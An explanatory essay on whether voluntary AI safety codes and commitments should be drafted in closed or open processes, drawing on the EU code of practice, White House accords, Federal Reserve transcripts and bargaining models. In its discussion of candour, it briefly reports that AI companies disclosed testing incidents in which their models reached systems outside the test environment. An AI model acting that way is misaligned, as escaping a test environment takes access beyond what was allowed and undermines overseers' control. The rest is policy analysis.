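# Closed and Open Drafting of Voluntary AI Safety Codes and Commitments

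## What is being drafted, and what closed and open mean

Voluntary AI safety codes and commitments are texts in which AI companies promise to take precautions, such as testing a model before release or letting an outside auditor examine their safeguards. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments have sponsored several since 2023.

Drafting is closed when only invited parties take part and outsiders cannot observe the deliberation. It is open when outsiders can take part, observe, or comment on drafts before adoption. Most processes are closed in some respects and open in others. The mix may affect how frankly participants speak, whether they can trade concessions across issues, and whether outsiders have reason to accept the resulting text.

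### Three kinds of text

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced such promises from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the announcement significant but found it unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation. A company that signs a commitment and then does not comply risks embarrassment and the displeasure of the government that collected its signature. In the United States, a regulator could in principle also treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice.

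The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a text of the same kind. It contains no penalties and had no timeline at signing, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

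A code of practice is a detailed set of measures that companies may sign up to, sometimes to show that they comply with a law. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI serves this purpose under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the future code as a central tool that providers should be able to rely on to demonstrate compliance. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta must still meet all the Act's requirements, but has to show its compliance another way. A signatory that neglects the code also remains bound by the Act, and loses its easiest way to show compliance.

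A consensus standard is a technical document that a standards body adopts under rules on participation, comment and objection. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work with AI. Companies follow a standard rather than sign it, and may pay a certifier to confirm that they comply. A company that ignores it breaks no law, but may lose customers who want to see the certificate, and the consequences are more serious where a contract or statute refers to the standard.

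These differences affect the drafting. If companies can refuse to sign without consequences, the drafters have to satisfy every company they want to sign, and any of those companies can insist on deleting a term. If a law backs the text, refusing has greater consequences, and people outside the industry have a stronger interest in the wording.

### Five questions under two words

"Closed" and "open" sound like the two ends of one scale. In practice they cover five questions, and a process can be open on one and closed on the next:

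- Who may take part in writing and negotiating the text?
- Who may watch?
- Who may comment on drafts?
- May anyone attribute a statement to the person who made it?
- What do the drafters publish afterwards, and when?

The EU code shows how far the answers can diverge. Its chairs, the experts who led the four working groups, put the third draft on a public website in March 2025 and encouraged all readers to visit it. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written feedback had to come through a survey that went only to working-group participants and to observers of the plenary, the assembly of everyone the AI Office had admitted. Observers could therefore comment as well as watch, but the wider public had no formal way to respond.

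Headcounts are a poor guide to participation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). In its closing message to participants, the European AI Office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings, and more than 1,600 feedback responses over three rounds of drafting. That is little more than one response per stakeholder. Some responses may have been long and influential, and some stakeholders may have spoken through an association, but the totals do not show whose input changed the text.

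The usual way to limit attribution is the Chatham House Rule, published by Chatham House, the London policy institute. Under the Rule, people at a meeting may use what they learn there, but may not reveal who said it, who else attended, or which organisations any of those people belong to. Chatham House treats "off the record" as a stricter condition, for occasions when the Rule is not enough.

The European Commission applied the Rule to a workshop for AI model providers early in the drafting of the code, and promised high-level minutes to every participant in the plenary. Hundreds of people could thus learn roughly what the providers had argued, but not which provider had argued it. The Rule protects anonymity less than it appears to, however, because few companies build frontier models and their policies differ. A remark about releasing a model for free download, for example, narrows the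 list of possible speakers.

Publication is not automatic either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private after a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026, and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about it. Timing also matters, because outsiders can judge a text published on signing day but have a chance to change it only if a draft appears before adoption.

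### Seeing the process and hearing the reasons

The distinction between transparency of process and transparency of reasons applies across the five questions. Transparency of process lets outsiders see who said and proposed what. Transparency of reasons lets them learn the reasons for the text's provisions without seeing the deliberation. A committee can meet in private and then publish a full justification of every clause, or it can broadcast its sessions without explaining which arguments decided the outcome.

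The 2023 commitments had little of either. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had promised technical means of identifying AI-generated audio and images but apparently not text. They could not tell whether this was because marking text is technically hard or because there were political obstacles. A sentence of explanation would have settled the question without a transcript of the talks.

The EU drafters offered more explanation. They issued two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer with the third draft, and the AI Office committed to publishing its assessment of whether the finished code was adequate. But drafters write such explanations themselves, and may give a respectable reason instead of the one that decided the matter. Outsiders can judge whether a stated reason is good, but they can't check whether it was the real one without some view of the process.

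### The stages of drafting

Drafting has five stages: someone sets the agenda, someone writes a first text, the parties bargain over it, they adopt it, and they later revise or extend it. Each stage can be closed or open independently of the others.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the 2026 accord to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at a state dinner the week before the signing, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. By contrast, legislators set the agenda for the EU code in a public statute, and the AI Office then invited applications to take part.

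Zuckerberg also discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent the accord's first draft to other executives before the lunch, according to the account relayed in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Independent experts wrote the EU drafts. A few people did the writing in both cases, but the processes differed in who saw the drafts next and how soon.

Two of the five people who spoke to Politico said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the accord before the lunch, as Stan recounted. Most of the bargaining may therefore have been over by the time the lunch began. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, which is typical of closed drafting because outsiders learn about it through leaks. The EU process split its bargaining across separate meetings. All plenary participants could join working-group discussions, while model providers and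 representatives of member states had dedicated workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

Adoption tends to be the most visible stage, even when everything before it was private. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Trump published the accord on his Truth Social account with a page of signatures.

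Codes and commitments are also revised after publication, which attracts less notice. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024, and by February 2025 the government had added more organisations to the list of those that agreed. The AI accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when US officials met its six signatories. The companies were to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A White House statement made these deadlines public, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarised it.

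Opening the process late does not make up for starting it closed, because people who comment on a draft mostly respond to what is in it and find it harder to add a subject that the first drafters left out.

The table gives the answers for five cases. The column on standards committees describes common practice, because the rules differ between bodies.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Typical standards committee | White House accord, 2026 |
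|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part? | The White House and seven companies; any others not publicly known | Governments and AI companies; who held the pen is not publicly known | Expert chairs, and about 1,000 stakeholders at first; extra workshops for providers and member states | Experts from member organisations or national bodies | Invited executives and some officials; full list of editors not publicly known |
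| Who may watch? | No outsiders, as far as is known | No outsiders, as far as is known | Plenary observers | Usually members and accredited observers | No outsiders; the lunch was private |
| Who may comment on drafts? | No public round known | No public round known | Plenary participants and observers, in three rounds | Usually the public, for a fixed period | Executives who received the draft; no public round known |
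| May anyone attribute statements? | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not from the provider workshop; practice elsewhere varied or is not publicly known | Written comments usually carry a name; practice for speech varies | Not publicly known |
| What do the drafters publish, and when? | Final text, at the announcement | Final text, at the summit; more signatories later | Drafts during the process, then the final text; workshop minutes go to participants only | The adopted standard, often for a fee | Final text and signatures, on signing day |

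### Who the negotiators act for

The people who draft a code usually represent someone else. A policy director speaks for a company, an official for a ministry, a campaigner for a group's members, and a standards delegate for an employer or a national body. Economists call the representative the agent and the party represented the principal. An agent has to find terms that both the other side and the principal will accept, and the principal can still disown the result.

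In 2026, a White House team spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, and consulted a range of industry executives on it. In May, David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, talked Trump out of it in a last-minute call. This surprised the chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, whose account again relies on unnamed people. Trump later signed a slimmer version. The officials who had consulted the executives could not guarantee the outcome.

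Company negotiators are in a similar position. The executives who signed the accord promised that an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the safety controls. Executives answer to their boards, so they were promising something that their superiors would have to carry out. The December wording was cautious: the companies "will aim" to have these committees meet by the end of January.

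An agent whom outsiders can watch faces an audience cost, meaning that it loses standing with those it represents if they see it concede. It is also tempted to posture, taking a harder position than it holds in order to impress people outside the room. Closed drafting reduces both problems, but it also stops the principal from checking whether the agent made a sensible trade or simply gave in. A company can at least question its negotiator afterwards, whereas members of the public whom a model might harm often have no agent in a closed room, unless they count the government as theirs.

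### Three claims to test

The first claim is that closed drafting encourages candour, meaning that participants say what they know, doubt or would accept, even when it is damaging to admit. AI companies know things about their models that no one else does, and a company may keep quiet if a rival, a journalist or a litigant can quote it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Before anyone signed the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all publicly disclosed testing incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. But on signing day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies do admit some damaging things in public, but whether they admit more in private is an empirical question.

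A second claim is that closed drafting makes compromise easier, especially when each side accepts a term it dislikes in return for one it values and they adopt all the terms together. Such a deal is fragile while half finished, because people may see the concession before the gain. But privacy does not guarantee a trade. In 2023 the seven companies disagreed about releasing models for free download. Instead of settling the dispute, they left it out of their joint text, which gave no details on how they would decide.

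The third claim is that openness aids legitimacy. People who must live with a text have more reason to accept it if they could take part in drafting it or could see that the procedure was fair. They might also accept a text because it works, however few people wrote it. Meta refused to sign the EU code, even though the code had far wider participation than either White House text. That refusal is weak evidence against the claim, since a company's willingness to sign a text differs from the public's reasons to accept it. The code also differs from the White House texts in length and in the law behind it, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of open drafting.

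## Candour in closed and public meetings

The claim that closed drafting encourages candour rests on four premises:

- Being observed makes it costly to admit a weakness or change one's mind.
- Closing the room removes that cost.
- Participants then reveal more of what they know.
- The text improves as a result.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. A speaker may fear the people in the room more than the public, and a committee may hear an admission and do nothing with it. The best evidence comes from constitution-making, monetary policy and laboratory experiments, and it supports the premise about observation better than the premise about the text.

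### The secrecy rule at Philadelphia

The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 agreed at the outset not to publish or pass on members' remarks without permission. James Madison, who took the fullest notes, defended the rule more than forty years later in a conversation with the historian Jared Sparks. He argued that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to hold their ground for the sake of consistency, while in private they kept an opinion only as long as they thought it right. Madison doubted that a public convention could have agreed on any constitution.

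George Mason, another delegate, supported secrecy for a different reason. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) quotes him calling it "a proper precaution" against mistakes and misrepresentations while the work was unfinished, because the parts might look quite different once the whole was complete. Holding back the drafts until they were coherent would have met Mason's concern about readers, but not Madison's about speakers, who need to know that nobody will connect them with an opinion they have abandoned. The drafters of the EU code gave up Mason's protection when they published early drafts, but kept some of Madison's by limiting attribution in the provider workshop.

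Madison's account is the testimony of one participant who was proud of the result, and there was no public convention to compare. The political theorist Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares Philadelphia with the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of public galleries. Elster distinguishes arguing, in which speakers try to persuade each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises. An audience makes open threats and appeals to self-interest embarrassing, so speakers argue more, but it also makes them reluctant to admit that an opponent's argument was better. Private debate therefore leaves more room for bargaining, but the arguments made there are more likely to change minds. The two assemblies differed in much besides publicity, including their size and the threat of violence in Paris,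 so the comparison can suggest how publicity affects debate but can't measure the effect.

### An adviser who wants to look competent

An invented example shows how concern for reputation can suppress a warning. A committee drafting a safety code thinks a certain model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An adviser runs a test that is right 70% of the time, and the result is "unsafe". Out of 100 such models, the test would flag 14 of the 20 unsafe ones and 24 of the 80 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 14 in 38 chance of being unsafe, or about 37%. The committee ought to hear that the risk has nearly doubled. But if outsiders will judge the adviser on whether a one-word verdict turns out to be right, she says "safe", which is still correct 63% of the time, and the committee doesn't learn of the increased risk.

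Closing the meeting would not reveal her actual estimate. If her colleagues also judge her on whether she is right, she has the same reason to say "safe" to them. The problem arises because the committee asks for a verdict and she is rewarded for accuracy. The committee could fix it by asking for a probability instead, in public or in private. Privacy helps only if she has another reason not to say "37%" in public, for example because newspapers would report it as an alarm.

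Prat modelled a case in which observation itself causes the damage. An adviser receives a private reading about the state of the world and recommends one of two actions. Able advisers get more reliable readings than others, but nobody, including the adviser, knows whether she is able. She wants the person she advises to think she is. Prat also assumes that whatever the reading indicates is more likely true than false, a condition the 37% warning does not meet.

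Prat's numerical example can be applied to model testing. In this version, half of all models are unsafe and half of all advisers are able. An able adviser always recognises a safe model but is right only half the time about an unsafe one. A less able adviser is right half the time about both. Getting an "unsafe" reading is therefore embarrassing, because only one in three advisers who get it are able, compared with three in five of those who get a "safe" reading.

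Suppose outsiders can see the adviser's recommendation and expect advisers to follow their readings. If she says "safe" and the model proves safe, she looks able. If she says "safe" and it proves unsafe, her reputation doesn't change, because able advisers do no better than others on unsafe models. But if she says "unsafe" about a safe model, she shows that she is not able. So she and every other adviser say "safe" whatever their readings, and the advice is right half the time. If outsiders see only whether the decision turned out well, she does best by following her reading, which is right five times in eight. Outsiders also learn more about her ability that way, because success now depends on skill.

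Observed advisers are drawn towards whichever verdict makes them look clever. If able advisers were instead the ones who never missed a hazard, then by the same arithmetic every observed adviser would say "unsafe". AI safety researchers often make their reputations by finding flaws, so publicity could plausibly produce either too many warnings in this field or too few.

Prat does not conclude that secrecy is better in general. When neither verdict would make an adviser look much better than the other, she still follows her own reading of the evidence while observed, and observers learn more about her ability. The danger also shrinks when the consequences of a decision are easy to see, because a bluff is more likely to fail. Prat infers that outsiders should not see advice before they can see its results. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working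 papers behind a public decision only once citizens can begin to judge its effects.

The consequences of a safety code are hard to see, because a clause may take years to matter and, if it works, the accident it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. Prat's reasoning therefore favours a long period of confidentiality, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hold the drafters to account sooner. However, the adviser in Prat's model gets her information without effort, whereas real advisers have to prepare and may prepare more if they are being watched.

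### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an accidental test of both effects. It has seven governors, one of whom chairs it, and twelve presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. The transcripts therefore record the same people speaking before and after they knew their words would be published.

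Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had told Congress that publication would inhibit members from trying out half-formed ideas and leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a version of that fear on 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. Formal votes were nearly always unanimous, so the study used Meade's reading of the transcripts to record whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or spoke in favour of a higher or lower one. Members voiced less disagreement with him after 1993, which Meade and Stasavage interpreted as conformity.

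A before-and-after comparison has an obvious weakness because the economy also changed, and with it how much there was to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tried to address this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They processed the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan with an algorithm that groups words into topics and estimates how much of each statement concerns each one. Their main tests followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They separated the first main part of each meeting, in which members presented prepared views on the economy, from the second, in which Greenspan proposed a policy and the others gave less scripted responses.

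The second part became stiffer after 1993. The average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements, asked 29% fewer questions and cited 45% more numbers. Some of this may be an artefact, since the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections. The study also used the topics each member discussed to estimate the probability that the member would go along with Greenspan. On average, this measure of conformity did not change significantly. That appears to conflict with Meade and Stasavage's finding, although the two studies measured dissent differently.

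Hansen and colleagues then compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy or in the Fed's editing should affect all members in roughly the same way. The table shows how much more a member changed after 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years of experience at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

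| | Prepared discussion of the economy | Less scripted discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No significant difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No significant difference | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No significant difference | +9% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and, in the prepared discussion, raised a wider range of subjects than their colleagues. Once Greenspan had stated his position, they joined in less and agreed a little more. The increase in outright agreement was small compared with the fall in questions, and it depended on how dissent was measured. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's hand-coded record of dissent instead of their own estimate, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer significant. The loss of candour shows up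 mainly in newcomers saying less. For a drafting committee, this may be more serious than increased agreement, because the record doesn't show the questions that members chose not to ask.

Hansen and colleagues compared the benefit of better preparation with the loss from conformity by measuring influence, meaning how well one member's choice of topics predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next rose relative to veterans', by 0.8% to 5.5% on the committee and by 1.6% to 12.4% on Greenspan, depending on how they measured similarity. They concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They found almost no effect when they repeated the test with a false date, October 1990, which makes it less likely that they had picked up an older trend. Influence over topics is an indirect measure of information, though,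 since Greenspan could have taken up a newcomer's subject because it now came with statistics that would look good in print.

None of this shows that candour changed interest rates. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that members disagree widely in discussion, but that the final decision has historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than anyone else's. A frank remark mattered if it persuaded the chair, which sometimes took a while. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who came to see policy as evolving over at least a couple of meetings. In drafting a code, the equivalent of the chair is whoever controls the text.

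### A laboratory test with public votes

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) tested the argument in an experiment that controlled what each person knew. Committees of two decided whether to keep or change a status quo, and change needed both votes. Able members knew the right answer, while less able members had a clue that was probably correct. Before voting, the two could share their views in a straw poll and then chat freely, including about how good their information was. Another participant, in the role of the public, estimated the probability that each member was one of the able ones, and that estimate affected the member's pay.

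When the outside participant saw only the committee's decision, members shared what they knew truthfully. When the outsider could also read the discussion and see the votes, few members wanted to admit to having poor information, and committees made more mistakes. Less able members also had a reason to vote for an answer they no longer believed, because switching after the discussion would reveal their lower ability. This reproduces Madison's point about consistency in an experiment. Observation did not eliminate candour, and participants were more honest in the public chat than the theory had predicted.

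Most of the mistakes were failures to change the status quo when change was correct. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the members are able and the others have a clue that is right 70% of the time. A pair that shares everything will be wrong 7.5% of the time, whichever option is correct. If each member votes on her own information, the pair wrongly keeps the status quo in 28% of the cases that call for change and wrongly abandons it in 2% of the others. Fehrler and Hughes point out that someone who especially wants to avoid a mistaken change might therefore prefer public discussion. In a voluntary code, the status quo is usually the absence of an obligation, and a company can block a new obligation by threatening not to sign. If the laboratory result carries over, a failure to share information would tend to produce weaker codes.

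Fehrler and Hughes also tried private discussion with public individual votes. The error rate was close to that under full publicity, even though in theory members could have been as open with each other as under full secrecy. This was because a number of able members misled their partners in the straw poll. A partner who votes the wrong way as a result makes the able member look better by comparison. This is the most troubling finding for closed drafting of AI codes, where the talks may be private but signing is public and the participants compete for a reputation for being responsible.

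A committee can also keep its formal meetings open and have its real discussion beforehand. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that the Fed's committee arguably did this after 1993. According to Meyer, Greenspan visited governors individually in the week before a meeting. But Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they left the governors out, so these visits are unlikely to explain the change in the newcomers' behaviour.

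### What a closed room also permits

People in a closed meeting may speak frankly but rely on the wrong reasons. Simone Chambers argues in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that participants who face no outside challenge can settle on private reasons, which serve the interests of those present and would not persuade anyone else. She also warns that speakers in front of a mass audience are tempted to flatter it with shallow appeals. Her objection to closed meetings is strongest when everyone present has similar interests. For example, five AI companies might sincerely agree that a certain test is too expensive, with nobody there to ask about the consequences of doing without it.

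A company that has to openly present its proposal as serving the public may have to drop the parts that do not, even if it is insincere. Elster called this effect of publicity the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". The company will also find it awkward to argue against its stated position later. Madison wanted to escape this same pressure to be consistent. It is useful when it makes people keep a promise, but it can also stop them from correcting a mistake.

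Newer work on the Fed gives some quantitative support for this. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate each member's competence, policy leanings and concern for reputation, and calculates how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without publication. Publication led to better recommendations over the whole period, although secrecy did better in booms. The main reason was that under publication members suppressed their own leanings to appear competent and unbiased, which made them less candid about what they wanted but improved their advice. The estimate depends on a simplified model in which the economy is either in boom or in recession and both kinds of error matter equally, but it contradicts the assumption that revealing more leads to better decisions.

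In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), Daniel Naurin tested the civilising effect on business lobbyists by comparing how they argued to officials in private and in public. He found little sign that publicity made them more public-spirited. They already appealed to the public interest in private, because officials had little use for arguments that served only one firm. An official who will have to defend the text later may therefore provide some of the discipline that Elster attributed to an audience. But we can't tell from the lobbyists' appeals to the public interest whether their demands were any more reasonable.

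Secrecy can also let participants hide information from outsiders. Foreign investors can take a government to arbitration at a World Bank centre, where either side may insist that the ruling remain confidential. Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor (2016), in *Predictability Versus Flexibility*, found no official public record of the outcome in two-fifths of the 246 cases that concluded between 1972 and early 2012. They argue that confidentiality makes hard settlements possible and keeps the parties from posturing. *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) weighs this drawback of public bargaining against the gain in accountability. But confidentiality also lets a government that treated one investor badly hide this from the next. Both parties to the case may benefit while other investors lose information they need. AI companies and a government that wants a signing ceremony could similarly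 share an interest in keeping quiet about a weak safeguard.

### What AI developers may hold back, and from whom

The evidence from the Fed applies only partly to AI safety codes. Members of the Fed's committee spoke for themselves and shared a mandate, whereas a company's negotiator speaks under instruction and in front of competitors. Meeting in private might encourage a nervous newcomer to speak up, but it will not lead a negotiator to discuss a subject that the company's lawyers have forbidden.

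A company's reason for keeping something back also matters. Prat distinguishes secrecy that protects an adviser's incentives from secrecy that keeps information away from a third party who would misuse it. An embarrassing incident raises the incentive problem, while a trade secret or a method for getting round a safeguard mostly raises the third-party problem. A company might be proud of a trade secret and still refuse to discuss it. The table covers a closed meeting that includes rival companies and government officials.

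| What a company may hold back | Whose reaction it fears | What closing the room changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | The public, regulators and courts | It delays publicity, but officials hear the admission at once |
| Weak safeguards | The public, regulators and attackers | It keeps the weakness from most attackers, while rivals and officials learn of it |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals | Very little, since rivals are in the room |
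| Dangerous technical detail | Anyone who might use it to cause harm | Fewer people learn it, but each of them could leak it |

Closed meetings are best at keeping information from the public, but companies discussing incidents may worry more about regulators. Companies have already made some testing incidents public, and the details they haven't disclosed are likely to be more awkward, such as how long the company took to notice, which employees had warned about it, and how many similar events went unreported. A regulator can act on these details, so excluding journalists doesn't help a company that is worried about an official in the meeting, unless the official can promise not to use what the company says and has the authority to bind colleagues to that promise.

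A company that admits to its rivals that a safeguard fails gives them a sales argument, and competition law limits what competitors may tell each other. The European Commission's workshops for model providers brought these companies together, a setting better suited to discussing shared objections to a draft than to admitting failures. A company is more likely to admit a failure to one official or independent expert, who can tell the drafters that several developers have the same weakness without naming them, although anonymity is harder to protect with so few frontier developers.

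Closed discussions are hardest to keep private from the courts. In *United States v. Nixon*, the Watergate case of 1974, the Supreme Court endorsed the candour argument in a passage Prat quotes: people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes. A company's lawyers will assume that notes of a confidential drafting session could end up in evidence, and will advise its negotiators accordingly. Members of the Fed's committee also believed their discussions were private until the transcripts turned up.

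Drafters can often leave dangerous technical detail out of their discussions. To write a clause requiring companies to test whether a model helps with making a pathogen, they need to know that such tests exist and roughly how reliable they are, but they don't need to see the model's answers. They can leave out many trade secrets for the same reason.

A code written without knowledge of companies' incidents and weak safeguards may require the wrong things. But drafters can respond to even a full admission in opposite ways. If every company in the room concedes that it cannot meet a proposed security standard, the drafters might set a deadline and require progress reports, or they might lower the standard to what the companies already do. Someone who sees only the finished text would struggle to tell whether candour had made the clause realistic or just weaker.

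## Packaged compromises

Drafters may know what each side wants and still fail to agree on any clause, because each one leaves somebody worse off. One way to reach agreement is issue linkage, or trading one clause for another. Supporters of closed drafting argue that negotiators can make such trades more easily in private. The main objection is that these trades may leave people outside the negotiations worse off.

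### Two clauses that fail alone and pass together

Suppose AI developers and a government are negotiating a voluntary code with two possible clauses. One would have outside experts test each new model. The other would require the government to keep all test results confidential, including those from the developers' own tests. The table gives invented payoffs, measured against having no code. Either side can walk away, so a proposal passes only if both gain from it.

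| | Developers | Government |
|---|---|---|
| External testing | −3 | +5 |
| Confidential treatment of results | +5 | −2 |
| Both clauses together | +2 | +3 |

If the drafters take the clauses one at a time, the developers would block testing and the government would block confidentiality. The drafters would end up with no code, although both sides would prefer a code with both clauses to no code at all.

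Testing alone would be worth 2 points to the two sides combined. The developers would accept it if the government could pay them the equivalent of more than 3 points, but voluntary codes rarely include payments, so the confidentiality clause compensates them instead. The trade works because the sides value the issues differently. If confidentiality were worth only 2 points to the developers, the two clauses together would leave them 1 point worse off, and they would refuse.

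A package can also mislead people who judge a text by its published reasons. If the drafters say the confidentiality clause protects security, a reader who finds that reason weak could ask them to remove the clause, without realising that the developers accepted testing in return for it.

### A concession seen too early

Negotiators usually discuss clauses one at a time. Suppose they start with testing, and outsiders see the developers concede it before confidentiality is settled. Investors and other companies in the industry conclude that the developers' representatives gave in. If this audience cost is 3, the developers' total falls from +2 to −1.

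Developers who foresee this will not make the concession, so the deal never starts. If the loss instead came as a surprise and withdrawing could not undo it, they would do better to finish the deal and end at −1 than to withdraw and end at −3. An occasional leak may therefore do less harm to a package than a standing rule that lets everyone watch the drafting.

Whether an audience cost prevents a deal also depends on its size. The developers gain 2 from the package, so an audience cost of 1 would not stop them from signing in public. If the audience cost were 3, the government could still get them to sign by offering something worth more than 1 to them, as long as it gave up less than the 3 points it gains from the package. However, that offer might create an audience cost for the government too.

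Drafters can avoid the problem by closing the talks or by publishing the two clauses only as a pair. The second option would be enough if the audience judged the pair as a whole. George Mason supported secrecy at Philadelphia so that the text would be judged as a whole. That requires drafters to keep incomplete text private, but it does not require them to hide permanently how they reached the result.

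### A cost to people outside the room

We can now add a group that takes no part in the talks, such as people whom an unsafe model might harm. They lose 6 from confidentiality because they can no longer find out which models failed a test. The developers and the government still gain 2 and 3, so they sign. The total for all three is −1, so the world would have been slightly better off with no code, but the negotiators can't see this from their own payoffs.

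Giving the absent group a veto would prevent its loss but leave everyone at 0. Testing without confidentiality would be better, with a total of +2, but the developers would never accept it. Bringing the group in is more useful if it leads to different terms. Suppose the confidentiality clause let the government publish a summary of each result after six months, and this version were worth +4 to the developers, −1 to the government and −2 to the group. Combined with testing, it would give the developers +1, the government +4 and the group −2, for a total of +3.

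The developers and the government share 5 points under either version, so together they have no reason to look for the one that is easier on outsiders. The developers also have a reason to resist it. Officials might raise it on the group's behalf, but in this example the government's payoff does not include the group's loss.

Closed drafting therefore helps when the people in the room bear most of the package's burdens and an audience would punish them for conceding half of it. It shifts burdens to outsiders when they are the ones disadvantaged by the clause that wins over a reluctant party. Both can happen in the same deal, as they do here, so we cannot tell whether a package should have passed just from knowing that it could only have passed in private.

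### Why an audience makes negotiators tougher

The example simply assumed an audience cost. Several formal models try to explain how an audience changes what negotiators do.

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* models negotiators who answer to constituents. In open talks, unlike closed ones, constituents can follow the bargaining, which gives negotiators a reason to posture but also makes them easier to hold to account. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (Kucik and Pelc, 2015) cites Stasavage, among others, for the finding that domestic pressure on public talks leads negotiators to take more aggressive positions and make fewer compromises.

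Stasavage derives four hypotheses about the relative benefits of open and closed negotiation and about which actors prefer each. He finds support for them in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and the more recent dispute over opening the EU's Council of Ministers, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. Such disputes are good evidence of who wanted openness and why, but weaker evidence of how many compromises it prevents, because nobody can observe the same negotiation both in public and in private.

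Constituents who trust their negotiator gain little from watching the talks and lose if she postures for an audience, while those who suspect her of pursuing her own interests may accept a higher risk of deadlock in order to check on her. A company's board probably trusts its policy director more than the public trusts the company, so the board and the public could reasonably want different rules for the same talks.

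In Fingleton and Raith's (2005) model, negotiators want to look skilled. A seller and a buyer each send an agent to haggle over a price. Skilled agents are better at finding out the other side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. Neither the seller nor the buyer knows the other's reservation price or how skilled their own agent is. Skilled agents use what they know to choose the best bid, while unskilled agents try to pass for skilled ones by choosing randomly between aggressive and soft bids.

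Principals see every bid when negotiations are open, but only the outcome when they are closed. Fingleton and Raith's earlier working paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, explains that unskilled agents bargain more aggressively in open negotiations to mislead their principals about their ability. This makes delay or disagreement more likely, so closed negotiations are more efficient. The problem resembles the one in Prat's model of an adviser who wants to look competent, except that the agent bluffs with a demand instead of advice. For example, a company's negotiator who doesn't know how much testing the government would give up might demand that it drop the whole clause, because a negotiator who knew the government was about to yield would do the same.

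Fingleton and Raith's agents bargain over a single price. A package is probably more fragile in open talks, because a negotiator must visibly give something up on one issue to gain on another. This inference extends their argument and is not one of their results.

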